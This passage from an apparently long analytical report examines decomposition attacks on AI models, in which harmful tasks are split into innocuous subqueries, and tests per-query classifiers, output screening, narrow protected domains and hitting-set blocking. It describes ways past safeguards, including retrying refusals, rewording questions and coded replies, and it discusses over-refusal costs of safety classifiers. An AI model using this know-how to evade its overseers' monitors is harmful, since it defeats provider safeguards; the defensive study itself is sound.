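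In the 2024 coding results, Opus added 10 points to Llama 2 7B and 4 to Llama 2 13B, neither of which could do any of the tasks alone. It added 41 points to Llama 2 70B, but only 25 to Mistral 7B and 6 to Mixtral, which already succeeded about a quarter of the time. Five models are too few to establish a curve, but it makes sense that a very weak model can't use the help and a good one needs less of it. In Brown and colleagues' later experiments, Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5.

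How often the strong model refuses also matters. Liao and colleagues point out that outright refusals give the combining model little to use, so even a very capable model may contribute less if it refuses often. An attacker might then do better with a somewhat weaker open model that answers everything.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

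The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* studied hacking ability in more detail. It found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a short task, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

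These gaps suggest how long an attacker might depend on a closed model. If only closed models can do a difficult step in January, open ones may manage it by summer, and the attacker would then no longer need the closed model for it. Uplift would fall, but the attacker would be just as successful as before. A low uplift figure can therefore mean either that the closed model's safeguards work or that attackers can bypass them by using an open model.

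The length of that period is uncertain. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps made by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. Single benchmarks can also be misleading. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten leading American models on a test of finding known security flaws. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the same model six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones.

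### Is a provider responsible for the combination?

A provider can object that it controls only its own model and can't inspect what runs on a stranger's computer. If it stops writing ordinary programs because another model might add a flaw to them, it fails its honest customers, while the attacker can get the same program from a competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give this objection some support in *AI safety is not a model property*, where they argue that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside models. They still see value in testing models and in training them to refuse material that is harmful however it is used.

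Testing in combination answers part of this objection. Under this approach, a provider is responsible only for what its model adds to the abilities of open models that attackers already have. The provider can measure this before release by downloading the open models, and doesn't need anyone else's records. This takes considerable work, since the coding task alone produced 12,000 outputs from eight models. A provider also can't safely limit the test to the strongest open model. Mistral 7B did slightly worse than Mixtral when each was used alone, but much better when each was paired with Opus.

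A provider could not decide what to do from a large uplift alone. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that even a model whose only skill was explaining things well might help an attacker by simplifying difficult material for a weak model. They want developers to weigh the risks against the benefits, since the same skill helps programmers fix security flaws.

The competitor problem is harder to solve. Suppose three companies' models can all do the harmless step equally well. Each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, even though the three together make the attack possible. Comparing each model only with open models removes this excuse, but one company acting alone would still achieve little.

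### What developers share

The main channel for joint action is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies support. In testimony to Congress, its executive director listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks), threats (such as possible attackers and their methods), and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, early work included briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat reports.

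The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity, which are directly relevant to decomposition attacks. The update says the exchanges helped firms improve their safeguards, but it doesn't say how many warnings were sent, accounts closed or attacks stopped, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the sharing has made.

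This kind of sharing works best after one company has identified an attacker and can warn the others. It helps less if the attacker's requests look ordinary to every company. To connect those requests, companies would have to compare the records of customers none of them suspects, which goes well beyond the examples in the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that legal uncertainty about what companies may share can also undermine sharing, and calls for clearer protections.

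The Forum's members also don't include Z.ai or DeepSeek, which make some of the strongest open models. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies, but even if these two joined, they couldn't monitor copies people had already downloaded. Shared test datasets are more practical, because each company can run the same dual-use requests through its own model, give the answers to an open model and measure the result without exchanging customer records.

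## Why can a classifier that reads one query at a time miss the subqueries?

The simplest way for a provider to check the requests that reach its model is to classify each query separately. But a per-query classifier must treat an attacker and an ordinary user alike when they send exactly the same text, as when the firm's secretary and the curious employee both ask where the finance director will be on Thursday. Adding randomness doesn't help, because both then face the same chance of a refusal. A larger classifier or more training data doesn't help either, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two people.

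Suppose the model receives this question a million times, and 10 of those requests come from attackers. A provider that blocks the question stops all 10, but it also refuses 999,990 honest requests.

Even if the wording held a clue, attackers are so rare that most blocks would still fall on honest users. A classifier that caught 9 of the 10 attackers and blocked only 1% of the honest users would still block about 10,000 honest users, so only about one block in 1,100 would be right. A provider might accept that if the harm were grave and few people needed the answer, but people need the answers to many subqueries every day.

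### What indiscriminate blocking buys

A provider that cannot tell attackers from ordinary users can still make attacks fail more often by blocking some of both, as Sun and colleagues point out. Suppose a task needs five subqueries, the attacker sends each one once, and the provider blocks each independently with probability *b*. The attack succeeds only if all five get through:

*P*(success) = (1 − *b*)⁵

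At *b* = 1%, 95% of attacks succeed. At 10%, 59% succeed, and at 50%, 3% do. But the provider blocks matched benign requests at the same rate, so to stop nearly all attacks this way, it would have to refuse half of those requests too.

The formula overestimates how often blocking stops an attack, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the classifier blocks each query independently, but a classifier that blocks one question about a subject will often block the others too. If it always blocked or allowed all five together, 90% of attacks would succeed at *b* = 10%, not 59%. An attacker who can resend a blocked request succeeds even more often. Second, the formula assumes that the attacker needs an answer to every subquery. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 answered fewer than half of the subqueries, and the attack still did better than the weak model working alone.

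A provider that knows which pieces a task requires can block more efficiently. If honest users ask for the five pieces equally often, blocking one piece every time stops the attack and refuses 20% of the matched benign requests. Spreading the same number of blocks evenly over all five pieces would let 33% of attacks through. Sun and colleagues prove that, when attackers get a single attempt, the least disruptive piece to block is the necessary one that the fewest honest users want. But this works only if the provider foresaw the task, and it denies that piece to every honest user who wants it.

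### Leakage instead of forbidden text

Glukhov and colleagues (2025) reach a similar trade-off without assuming that the attacker and the honest user send the same words. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary*, such as someone using a jailbreak, wants a particular forbidden output and either gets it or doesn't. An *inferential adversary*, such as someone using a decomposition attack, wants to know the answer to a forbidden question and can get closer to it through permitted replies.

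Success for an inferential adversary is therefore a matter of degree. Let *p*₀ be the attacker's belief in the correct answer before the exchange, and *p*₁ the belief afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define *impermissible information leakage* as:

*L* = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

Suppose the employee puts the chance of a merger at 10% before asking about calendars and 90% afterward. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × log(9), or about 1.98. The logarithm measures the relative growth in the employee's belief. Multiplying by *p*₁, the later probability, keeps the leakage small when the answer still seems unlikely. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but it leaves the employee almost as ignorant as before, and its leakage is only about 0.02. If a forbidden question has several acceptable answers, such as different programs that would all do the same damage, the formula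 adds up the leakage for each.

Glukhov and colleagues turn this measure into a condition on defences, which they call *information censorship*. Because a model's replies can vary, they average the leakage over all the replies that the attacker might receive after filtering. A defence meets the condition if this average stays below a chosen limit, ε, for every set of *k* queries and every attacker in a stated class, whatever that attacker believed at the start. Like differential privacy, the condition limits what an outsider can learn instead of listing forbidden outputs. However, it counts only shifts in belief towards forbidden answers, so a defence that left the employee certain that no merger was planned would satisfy it.

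A per-query classifier can only limit the leakage from each reply separately. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each reply leaks at most ε, then *k* replies together leak at most *k*ε plus a term for how the replies depend on one another. In the simplest case, where that term is zero, a provider that wanted to keep the total to at most 0.5 over 50 queries would have to hold each reply to 0.01. It would also have to guess how many queries an attacker might send, and the limit for each reply approaches zero as that number grows.

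One defence that can meet the condition adapts a survey method that randomises some answers to protect respondents. The filter returns the model's real reply with probability *t*, and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty message. If the choice doesn't depend on the content, the attacker learns nothing from an empty message, so the average leakage is *t* times what the real reply would have leaked. To reduce the leakage from 1.98 to about 0.2, the filter would have to withhold nine replies out of ten. It would withhold the secretary's replies at the same rate, so the blocking would again be indiscriminate.

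Glukhov and colleagues show that the cost to honest users is not peculiar to this method. They measure an honest user's benefit as the information gained about that user's own question, and prove that under any defence that meets the condition:

benefit ≤ ε + *H* + *C*

*H* is how uncertain someone who already knew the forbidden answer would still be about the answer to the honest question. *C* is the information in the reply that moves an attacker towards permitted answers. The limit uses the forbidden question and attacker that make *H* + *C* smallest. If anyone who knew about the merger could work out where the finance director will be on Thursday, *H* is close to zero, and the secretary can learn hardly more than ε unless the reply also steers attackers towards a permitted answer. If knowing about the merger doesn't help anyone work out which hotel the director prefers, *H* is larger,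 and the assistant may be able to answer that question fully.

The result sets an upper limit on usefulness, so a real defence could be much less useful. It is also hard to apply, because checking the condition would require a provider to list every forbidden question and specify what attackers might already believe about each one, which seems impossible for a general chatbot. The theory is mainly valuable for explaining why no filter can avoid the trade-off when honest and forbidden questions depend on the same knowledge.

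### Tests against working filters

The experiments in the same paper tested existing filters, not a defence that meets the condition. Glukhov and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions from WMDP that at least one of two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, labelled unsafe. This gave them 126 questions on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on cybersecurity. They then placed the same two classifiers in front of the target model, along with a third that detects jailbreaks. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also checked each request together with the reply. If any classifier flagged the exchange, the attacker received nothing.

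Three small models took turns as the attacker, sending six queries per question. For comparison, the same models ran PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt until another answers it. Because the questions were multiple choice, the researchers could measure the attacker's belief by the probability it gave each option before and after the exchange. In one successful case, the probability of the correct option rose from 10% to 98.5%, a leakage of about 2.25.

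Decomposition leaked more information than PAIR on average, and the filters flagged it less often. It also worked about as well on a target that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Unlearning had cut the target's own WMDP score from 66% to 37.5%, and its score on a broad general-knowledge test from 82.4% to 76%. The subqueries may have drawn on background knowledge that unlearning left in place, although the researchers could not tune the method for this model.

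These results support a comparison between two attacks more than a claim about danger. The filters blocked direct questions by design, since the same classifiers had selected the questions. The experts behind WMDP did not consider its questions explicitly dangerous, so some of the blocks may have been false positives, which an attacker could avoid just by removing an alarming word.

Some subqueries failed because they referred to code that the attacker had forgotten to include, and the target replied that it had nothing to examine. Others failed because they repeated the original question, which asked for a single fact and couldn't be broken down. A per-query classifier is most likely to catch the repeated questions, since the forbidden question is still in the text.

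### How much real subqueries give away

Outside the limiting case, an attacker's subqueries may differ from ordinary requests in wording or subject, and a classifier can use the difference. Brown and colleagues tested how well Llama-Guard-3-8B could tell two groups of subqueries apart. They labelled as harmful the subqueries that a small model had written while trying to answer questions from their own test set, which leading models refuse. They labelled as harmless the subqueries from ordinary WMDP questions, which the same leading models answer.

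The usual measure for such a test is the *AUC* (area under the curve). A classifier scores each text by how harmful it seems. If we pick one harmful and one harmless text at random, the AUC is the probability that the harmful one has the higher score. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. Brown and colleagues ran the test twice, training the classifier on a fifth of the labelled texts before the second run.

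| Attack | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Subqueries | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Before training, the classifier ranked a harmful subquery above a harmless one only 60% of the time. Training helped a lot, but the conditions favoured the defender because the training and test examples came from the same attacking model. A real provider would lack labelled samples from each new attacker. Brown and colleagues also found that, in Llama-3-8B's internal representations, the jailbreak prompts lay close to refused questions, while most subqueries lay close to questions that models answer. Splitting a task into more parts made the subqueries look more harmless.

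A provider can't tell from the AUC alone how many attacks a classifier would stop at a tolerable false-block rate. For a rough estimate, suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-block rate of 1%, a classifier with an AUC of 0.60 would catch about 2.5% of harmful subqueries, and one with an AUC of 0.76 would catch about 9%. If an attack needed five subqueries to pass, and blocks were independent, 88% of attacks would get past the first classifier and 62% past the second. Blocking 1% of queries at random would let 95% through. Even a weak signal can therefore help when an attacker has to pass the same check several times, though most attacks would still succeed.

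Llama-Guard-3-8B dates from 2024, and developers now use stronger classifiers of their own, but there is less evidence on newer classifiers. Three of them, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian 4.1, let through about 97% of the DecompBench subqueries. At that rate, a given classifier would flag at least one subquery in about 17% of six-part tasks, if its flags were independent. But Kothamasu and colleagues included no requests from ordinary users in this check, so we can't tell whether the classifiers flag these subqueries more often than honest requests.

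Sun and colleagues tested the hardest comparison, between an attacker's subqueries and benign requests for the same functionality. They assembled 91 programming tasks related to cyberattacks, which together require 365 pieces of functionality. For these pieces they generated 11,393 matched benign requests, and kept a request only if the service's answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the attacker's subquery. They also collected many ordinary, unrelated requests.

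A simple classifier based on words and letter sequences could tell requests for the listed pieces from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.986, but it could not tell the attacker's subqueries from the matched benign requests. Its AUC on that second task was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC had been 0.9999 before the researchers deleted a 162-character opening that every matched benign request shared and the attacker's subqueries lacked. Deleting it also lowered the AUC of Granite Guardian, a general safety classifier, from 0.66 to 0.50.

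The attack success rate followed the same pattern. With a threshold that blocked 1.3% of the matched benign requests, the word-based classifier let through 94.6% of attacks when attackers had one attempt. Each task needs about four subqueries, so blocking 1.3% of subqueries at random would let through about 95% of attacks. The classifier was excellent at recognising what people were asking for, but this didn't measurably help it identify attackers.

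These tests suggest that how well a classifier detects subqueries depends heavily on which benign requests it must distinguish them from. Subqueries can be easy to pick out from unrelated traffic. The test by Brown and colleagues was harder because both groups concerned similar subjects, and the AUC was between 0.60 and 0.76. The AUC was close to chance when Sun and colleagues matched benign requests to the subqueries. The comparison is loose because the tests used different classifiers and subjects. Sun and colleagues also wrote their matched requests with AI models instead of finding them in real traffic, so nobody knows how many real subqueries have such close counterparts. A provider could estimate this from its own logs by checking how often ordinary users ask for the same things.

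A classifier that reads one query at a time seems to miss subqueries more because it lacks context than because it is too small. Liao and colleagues gave general-purpose models one subquery along with others from the same task, and asked whether the underlying task was harmful. Qwen3-8B recognised 41% of the harmful cases when given one other subquery and 77% when given five. With five, a slightly higher share of its harmful verdicts were also correct. The larger Qwen3-14B recognised fewer harmful cases in both conditions, 28% and 62%.

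### Does it help to screen the answers?

Output classifiers are better suited to jailbreaks than to decomposition attacks, because the reply to a harmless subquery is usually harmless as well. Suppose the employee initially thinks the merger is 10% likely, and each of three calendar answers is an independent clue that multiplies the odds by four. The employee's estimate rises to 31%, then 64%, then 88%. None of the replies mentions a merger, and any one alone would leave the employee thinking a merger was unlikely. A filter strict enough to block these replies would have to withhold much of the firm's calendar.

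Sun and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing two situations in which a provider receives the same requests from the same accounts. In one, three people pool their answers afterwards, and in the other they never meet. The model drafts the same replies in both, so anything the provider computes from the requests and drafts, including classifier scores, summaries and the model's internal activations, is also the same. The provider therefore can't use any of it to distinguish the two situations. The proof doesn't cover evidence from elsewhere, such as a verified identity or a record of what someone did with the answer, which could help the provider distinguish the two.

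Screening answers can still reduce what an attacker receives. A model's answer sometimes includes more than the user asked for, and an output classifier can catch a dangerous detail that the request didn't hint at. It is less likely to catch partial refusals. Across the eight models that Liao and colleagues tested, 7.2% of replies to subqueries were partial refusals and 3.2% were outright refusals. A classifier would probably rate a reply that combines a warning with an innocuous fact as safer than the fact alone.

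Output screening can also slow the service down. Chatbots normally display a reply while the model is still writing it. To screen the reply, a provider must either hold the text back until the classifier has checked it, which makes every user wait longer, or display the beginning immediately and risk users reading harmful text before the classifier flags it.

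## Does a narrow protected domain leave the needed subqueries unprotected?

A per-query classifier cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest user who sends the same words. It can still stop an attack if the task requires information that honest users rarely ask for, because the provider can block that information for everyone while refusing few honest users. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, takes roughly this approach to the most dangerous uses of its models. Its classifiers guard a small domain and leave surrounding subjects, such as general microbiology, open. This stops a decomposition attack only if the attacker can't reach the same result through the open subjects.

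### Why developers keep the domain small

A small domain reduces false blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first classifiers of this kind. The researchers began with a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it allowed topics such as high-school chemistry and common medications but not practical help with restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each entry, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them. They consider listing the permitted subjects essential because it limits wrongful refusals.

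An early prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and put security ahead of convenience refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public chat service. A later CBRN version refused about 1.74%. That drop came from a longer list of permitted subjects, more varied training examples and new thresholds rather than a smaller domain. A version for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. This suggests that a smaller domain also reduces refusals, although the 0.38 points are an increase and the 1.74% is a total.

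Developers also narrow the domain to concentrate on the worst outcomes. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a novice serious help only if it answers reliably, covers the great majority of the questions that come up, and provides specific detail instead of general knowledge. They therefore focused on stopping *universal jailbreaks*, which get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a domain, more than on stopping attackers who extract a few isolated facts.

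### What the published domains cover

Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they block "a narrow class of harmful information", which at first concerned only biological weapons. The aim was to stop a model from helping with a long process from beginning to end, beyond what people could already do without one. In its announcement, Anthropic said the new measures were not meant to address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons, non-universal jailbreaks, or single facts that are commonly available. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocks.

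Some of the highest success rates for decomposition attacks come from tasks outside the CBRN domain. Isak and Dressman tested phishing and an improvised incendiary weapon, and the DecompBench tasks involve data theft and fraud inside a company. Anthropic did not build the CBRN classifiers to catch such tasks, so these results don't show that the classifiers failed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the CBRN domain but changed how the classifiers work. The older system evaluated each answer without the request, so an attacker could have the model reply in a code that looked harmless on its own. The newer system evaluates the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. To save computation, it runs a very lightweight check of the model's internal activity on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

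The researchers paid outside red-teamers to attack four versions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused (%) | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 100 |
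| One classifier that sees both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The production version's refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first check sent about 5.5% of this traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-block rate was at most about 0.05%.

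The security results are less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the technical report published with the model, which describes a fast first classifier that determines whether content relates to biology. Only relevant content goes to a second classifier, which uses more computation. A provider can therefore examine a much larger domain than it blocks, and the extra examination takes more computation but causes no false blocks. By itself, this does little against decomposition, because the second classifier would presumably treat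 a question about general microbiology as ordinary and allow it.

### Did red-teamers assemble permitted answers?

Breaking a harmful task into innocuous-looking parts was a common technique among the estimated 183 people who actively attacked the prototype in Anthropic's 2024 red-teaming programme. But Sharma and colleagues scored each of the ten target questions separately. An AI grader compared the model's output with a checklist of details from an unsafeguarded model's answers, and the output succeeded if it earned at least half that model's score. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. The researchers also combined each person's reports, but only to count how many questions the person had answered. They did not measure what the person could have worked out from permitted answers.

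Cunningham and colleagues used much the same method with eight questions. They also studied what they call reconstruction attacks, but these are a form of payload splitting, in which the model itself reassembles the forbidden question.

Jailbreaks can make a model much less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that combined scattered fragments with disguised output, and to 49% under another. Anthropic argues that a jailbreak is unlikely to help an attacker much if it greatly reduces the model's capability. This argument applies less well to decomposition because each subquery can be in plain language, although Brown and colleagues found that splitting a task has its own drawback.

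The two programmes involved thousands of hours of work, but they measured how hard it is to get a forbidden answer, not how much permitted answers would help an attacker who combined them elsewhere. To test that, a developer could ask red-teamers to submit only questions that the classifiers allow, give the answers to an open model, and grade the final result with the same checklist. The misuse uplift would be the difference between that grade and the grade the open model gets alone.

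### When blocking a few pieces is enough

A narrow protected domain stops a decomposition attack if every set of subqueries that is enough to complete the harmful task includes at least one that is blocked.

Sun and colleagues represent the routes as a *completion hypergraph*. A hypergraph is a graph whose links can each join any number of points, not just two. In theirs, each point is a request that supplies one piece, and each link is a route. A *hitting set* is a set of blocked requests that includes at least one from every route.

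Sun and colleagues prove that a provider can be certain of stopping every attack only if the requests it blocks form a hitting set, meaning they include at least one request from every route to completing the task. If they miss a route, one attacker could be behind all the requests on it, and the provider couldn't rule this out from its records. That attacker would receive every answer and complete the task.

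A provider that chooses its protected domain in advance can let each point stand for a kind of request and give it a weight, *w*, equal to its share of ordinary traffic. If no request belongs to two kinds, the lowest possible cost is:

cost = min Σ *wᵢ*, adding up over the blocked kinds *i*

The minimum is over all sets of kinds that include at least one piece of every route.

Suppose six kinds of question, A to F, could help the firm's employee work out that a merger is coming. A concerns takeover lawyers and makes up 0.01% of the assistant's ordinary traffic. F makes up 0.1% and B makes up 1%. C, D and E are everyday questions about travel, meetings and rooms, and each makes up 5%. Three combinations reveal the merger: ABC, ADE and BDF.

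Blocking A closes the first two routes and blocking F closes the third, which together blocks 0.11% of ordinary traffic. If there is also a fourth route, CDE, which consists only of everyday questions, the firm has to block C, D or E to close it. Blocking A and D then closes all four routes while blocking the least ordinary traffic, 5.01%.

| Blocked | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | ABC | ADE | BDF | CDE |
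|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | closed | closed | open | open |
| A and F | 0.11 | closed | closed | closed | open |
| A and B | 1.01 | closed | closed | closed | open |
| A and D | 5.01 | closed | closed | closed | closed |

The extra route makes full protection about 46 times as expensive. If the firm doesn't know about CDE, it will block A and F and wrongly believe that the secret is safe. An estimate of the minimum cost from an incomplete list of routes may be too low but cannot be too high, because any set of blocks that closes every route on the full list also closes every route on the incomplete one.

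The block must also be larger if the attacker can get a blocked piece elsewhere. Suppose the employee learns A from a public chatbot. The routes ABC and ADE shrink to BC and DE, so blocking A achieves nothing. The smallest complete block is now B together with either D or E, at 6%. How narrow a provider's protected domain can be therefore depends partly on what other models, libraries and websites will supply.

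Sun and colleagues estimated that blocking a hitting set, meaning enough pieces to stop all 91 of their programming tasks, would require refusing 17.5% of the matched benign requests. Stopping only the quarter of tasks that can be blocked with the fewest benign refusals would require refusing 2.2%.

Both figures could be higher or lower in a real service. Each task had only one registered route, and blocking alternative routes would mean refusing more benign requests. The number of benign requests for each piece reflects how many variants passed the researchers' tests, not how often people ask for it. If real demand is as uneven as in the firm's example, a provider that blocks the least requested pieces could refuse far fewer benign requests.

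The estimate also assumes that the provider knows all the requests when choosing what to block. On a smaller group of tasks, Sun and colleagues compared this ideal choice with a policy that kept a perfect record of the pieces it had released and blocked any request that would complete a task. The ideal choice refused 17.1% of matched benign requests, compared with 22.4% for the record-keeping policy. The record-keeping policy refused more benign requests because it waited until a task was nearly complete and could not predict which earlier block would have closed several routes at once.

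### Do severe harms have bottlenecks?

The argument for a narrow domain is that the worst harms have rare, specialised steps that an attacker can't avoid. Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts and reports that the processes it worries about "frequently have one or more bottleneck steps". These processes also demand a lot of knowledge and skill and often fail. If questions about the bottlenecks are as rare in ordinary traffic as question A, a domain can be both narrow and effective. The 0.05% refusal rate shows that honest users seldom ask for what the classifiers block, but it would be just as low if the domain left an important route open.

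Assembling the permitted pieces also takes expertise. A route made of common steps may be longer, and the attacker has to know which steps matter and how they fit together. Anthropic's safeguards focus on people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and many of these people might fail to assemble the pieces. A helper model could supply some of the missing expertise. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a small model wrote useful subqueries for questions it couldn't answer itself.

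Sharma and colleagues also use a deliberately simple model of a long process, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

The calculation assumes that the classifiers guard every step. If only two of the ten steps fall in the protected domain and the model answers the other eight freely, the attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards is 0.6², or 36%. If the attacker can avoid those two steps, the classifiers offer no protection. A narrow domain therefore loses much of the benefit of making the attacker get past the safeguards many times.

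An attacker might get around a bottleneck by rephrasing the question, replacing the step, or finding the same knowledge in an adjacent subject. The 2024 programme provides direct evidence for rephrasing. Among its most serious reports, rewording a harmful question to seem innocuous was one of the two main successful strategies. Sharma and colleagues believe this mostly exploited the grading, because many of the answers earned points but were much less useful than answers from a model without safeguards. But they acknowledge that their checklists could not easily separate harmless knowledge from usable instructions. An attacker who combined several of these answers might gain more than any single answer's score suggests.

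The evidence that an attacker can replace a missing step is weaker. Brown and colleagues' attack gained from using GPT-5 even though the model left many subqueries unanswered. But an attacker who can eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice test may still be unable to complete a process that lacks a step.

Unlearning left background knowledge of adjacent subjects in place, and that knowledge may have been enough for Glukhov and colleagues' attack. However, their experiment also used multiple-choice questions and did not test a classifier like Anthropic's.

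Outsiders can't settle the dispute for biological weapons because they can't check whether every route contains a blocked step. Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models secret to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable. The word "frequently" is also weaker than the condition, which requires a blocked step on every route.

The bottleneck argument looks weaker for cyberattacks. Every DecompBench task consists of individually neutral operations, and Sun and colleagues found at least ten benign variants of each piece in their 91 tasks. Some cyberattacks therefore consist entirely of ordinary software work, which a narrow protected domain would not stop. The results don't measure how common such attacks are, because both teams chose tasks that they could split in this way.

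### What a wider domain would cost

A provider can widen its domain by adding more types of weapon or by adding the ordinary subjects around them. Adding more types of weapon need not cause many more false blocks, because honest users rarely ask for practical help with any such weapon. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the classifiers for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The later production version covers all CBRN weapons and refuses 0.05% of traffic. The two figures come from different traffic and models, but improvements in the classifiers seem to have more than offset any refusals added by the wider domain.

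Adding the ordinary subjects would block many more honest requests, and the provider would know that most of the requests it was blocking were honest. Blocking a kind of question that makes up 5% of traffic, like D, would refuse 100 times as many requests as the production version does. A more accurate classifier would not reduce the number of honest requests refused, because it would only get better at finding the ones the provider had decided to block.

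Neither Anthropic study reports a false-block rate for a domain that deliberately includes ordinary subjects. The prototype's 44% gives some idea of what can happen when a classifier treats far too much as dangerous, but the prototype overblocked because it was designed cautiously, not because it was meant to block general science.

An average over all traffic can also understate how often people who work in these subjects are wrongly blocked. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false blocks on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues found that their low-compute first check, used alone, flagged benign scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. If biology questions made up 1% of traffic and all the false blocks fell on them, an overall false-block rate of 0.05% would mean the provider refused 5% of biology questions.

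In a more extreme example from Sun and colleagues, one policy refused 25.5% of matched benign requests. It refused only 0.0155% of all benign requests in a traffic mix where matched requests made up 0.061% of the benign total. A developer that reports only the overall rate could hide how often a safeguard refuses benign requests close to the protected subject, so it should also report the rate for that subject and its neighbours.

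If different harmful tasks need the same pieces, one block can close routes to several tasks, so the number of benign requests blocked grows more slowly than the number of harms. When Sun and colleagues merged pieces so that tasks shared 80% of them, the share of matched benign requests that had to be blocked to stop every task fell from 17.5% to 13.4%. This reduction is modest, and protecting a domain of common requests would still mean blocking many benign ones.

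### Weighting by severity

A provider can accept more false blocks to prevent a worse harm. Suppose it would refuse up to 10% of ordinary requests to prevent a catastrophe, but no more than 1% to prevent a moderate fraud. If ABC, ADE and BDF are the only routes, blocking A and F stops them all and refuses 0.11% of ordinary requests, which is worthwhile in both cases. If CDE is also a route, blocking every route means refusing 5.01%, which the provider would accept to prevent the catastrophe but not the fraud.

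For the fraud, the provider must then decide whether to keep blocking A and F, even though this no longer closes every route. If CDE is as easy as the other routes, the provider refuses 0.11% of honest requests and prevents almost no fraud. If CDE takes expertise that most attackers lack, blocking A and F still stops most of them. The value of partial protection therefore depends on how much harder the remaining routes are, which the published red-teaming did not measure.

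Developers use severity mainly to justify guarding few subjects, but it can also justify guarding more subjects related to the worst harms. A provider that would accept a 10% refusal rate to prevent a catastrophe could refuse far more than 0.05% of queries. The extra refusals make sense only if attackers could not get the same information from another model or a textbook. Otherwise, honest users lose the answers and attackers are not hindered.

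## What does a monitor gain by reading a whole conversation or a whole account?

Blocking an everyday question for everyone mostly affects people who never ask for the other pieces. A stateful monitor can allow each question and block only the combination. Suppose questions about lawyers' bookings, executives' travel and press slots each appear in 5% of conversations with the firm's assistant. Refusing every question of one kind would affect 5% of conversations. If staff asked the three kinds independently, only 0.0125% of conversations would contain all three. In practice the questions would cluster, because someone organising an announcement has reason to ask several of them, but the share with all three could not exceed 5%.

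### Judging the conversation again at each turn

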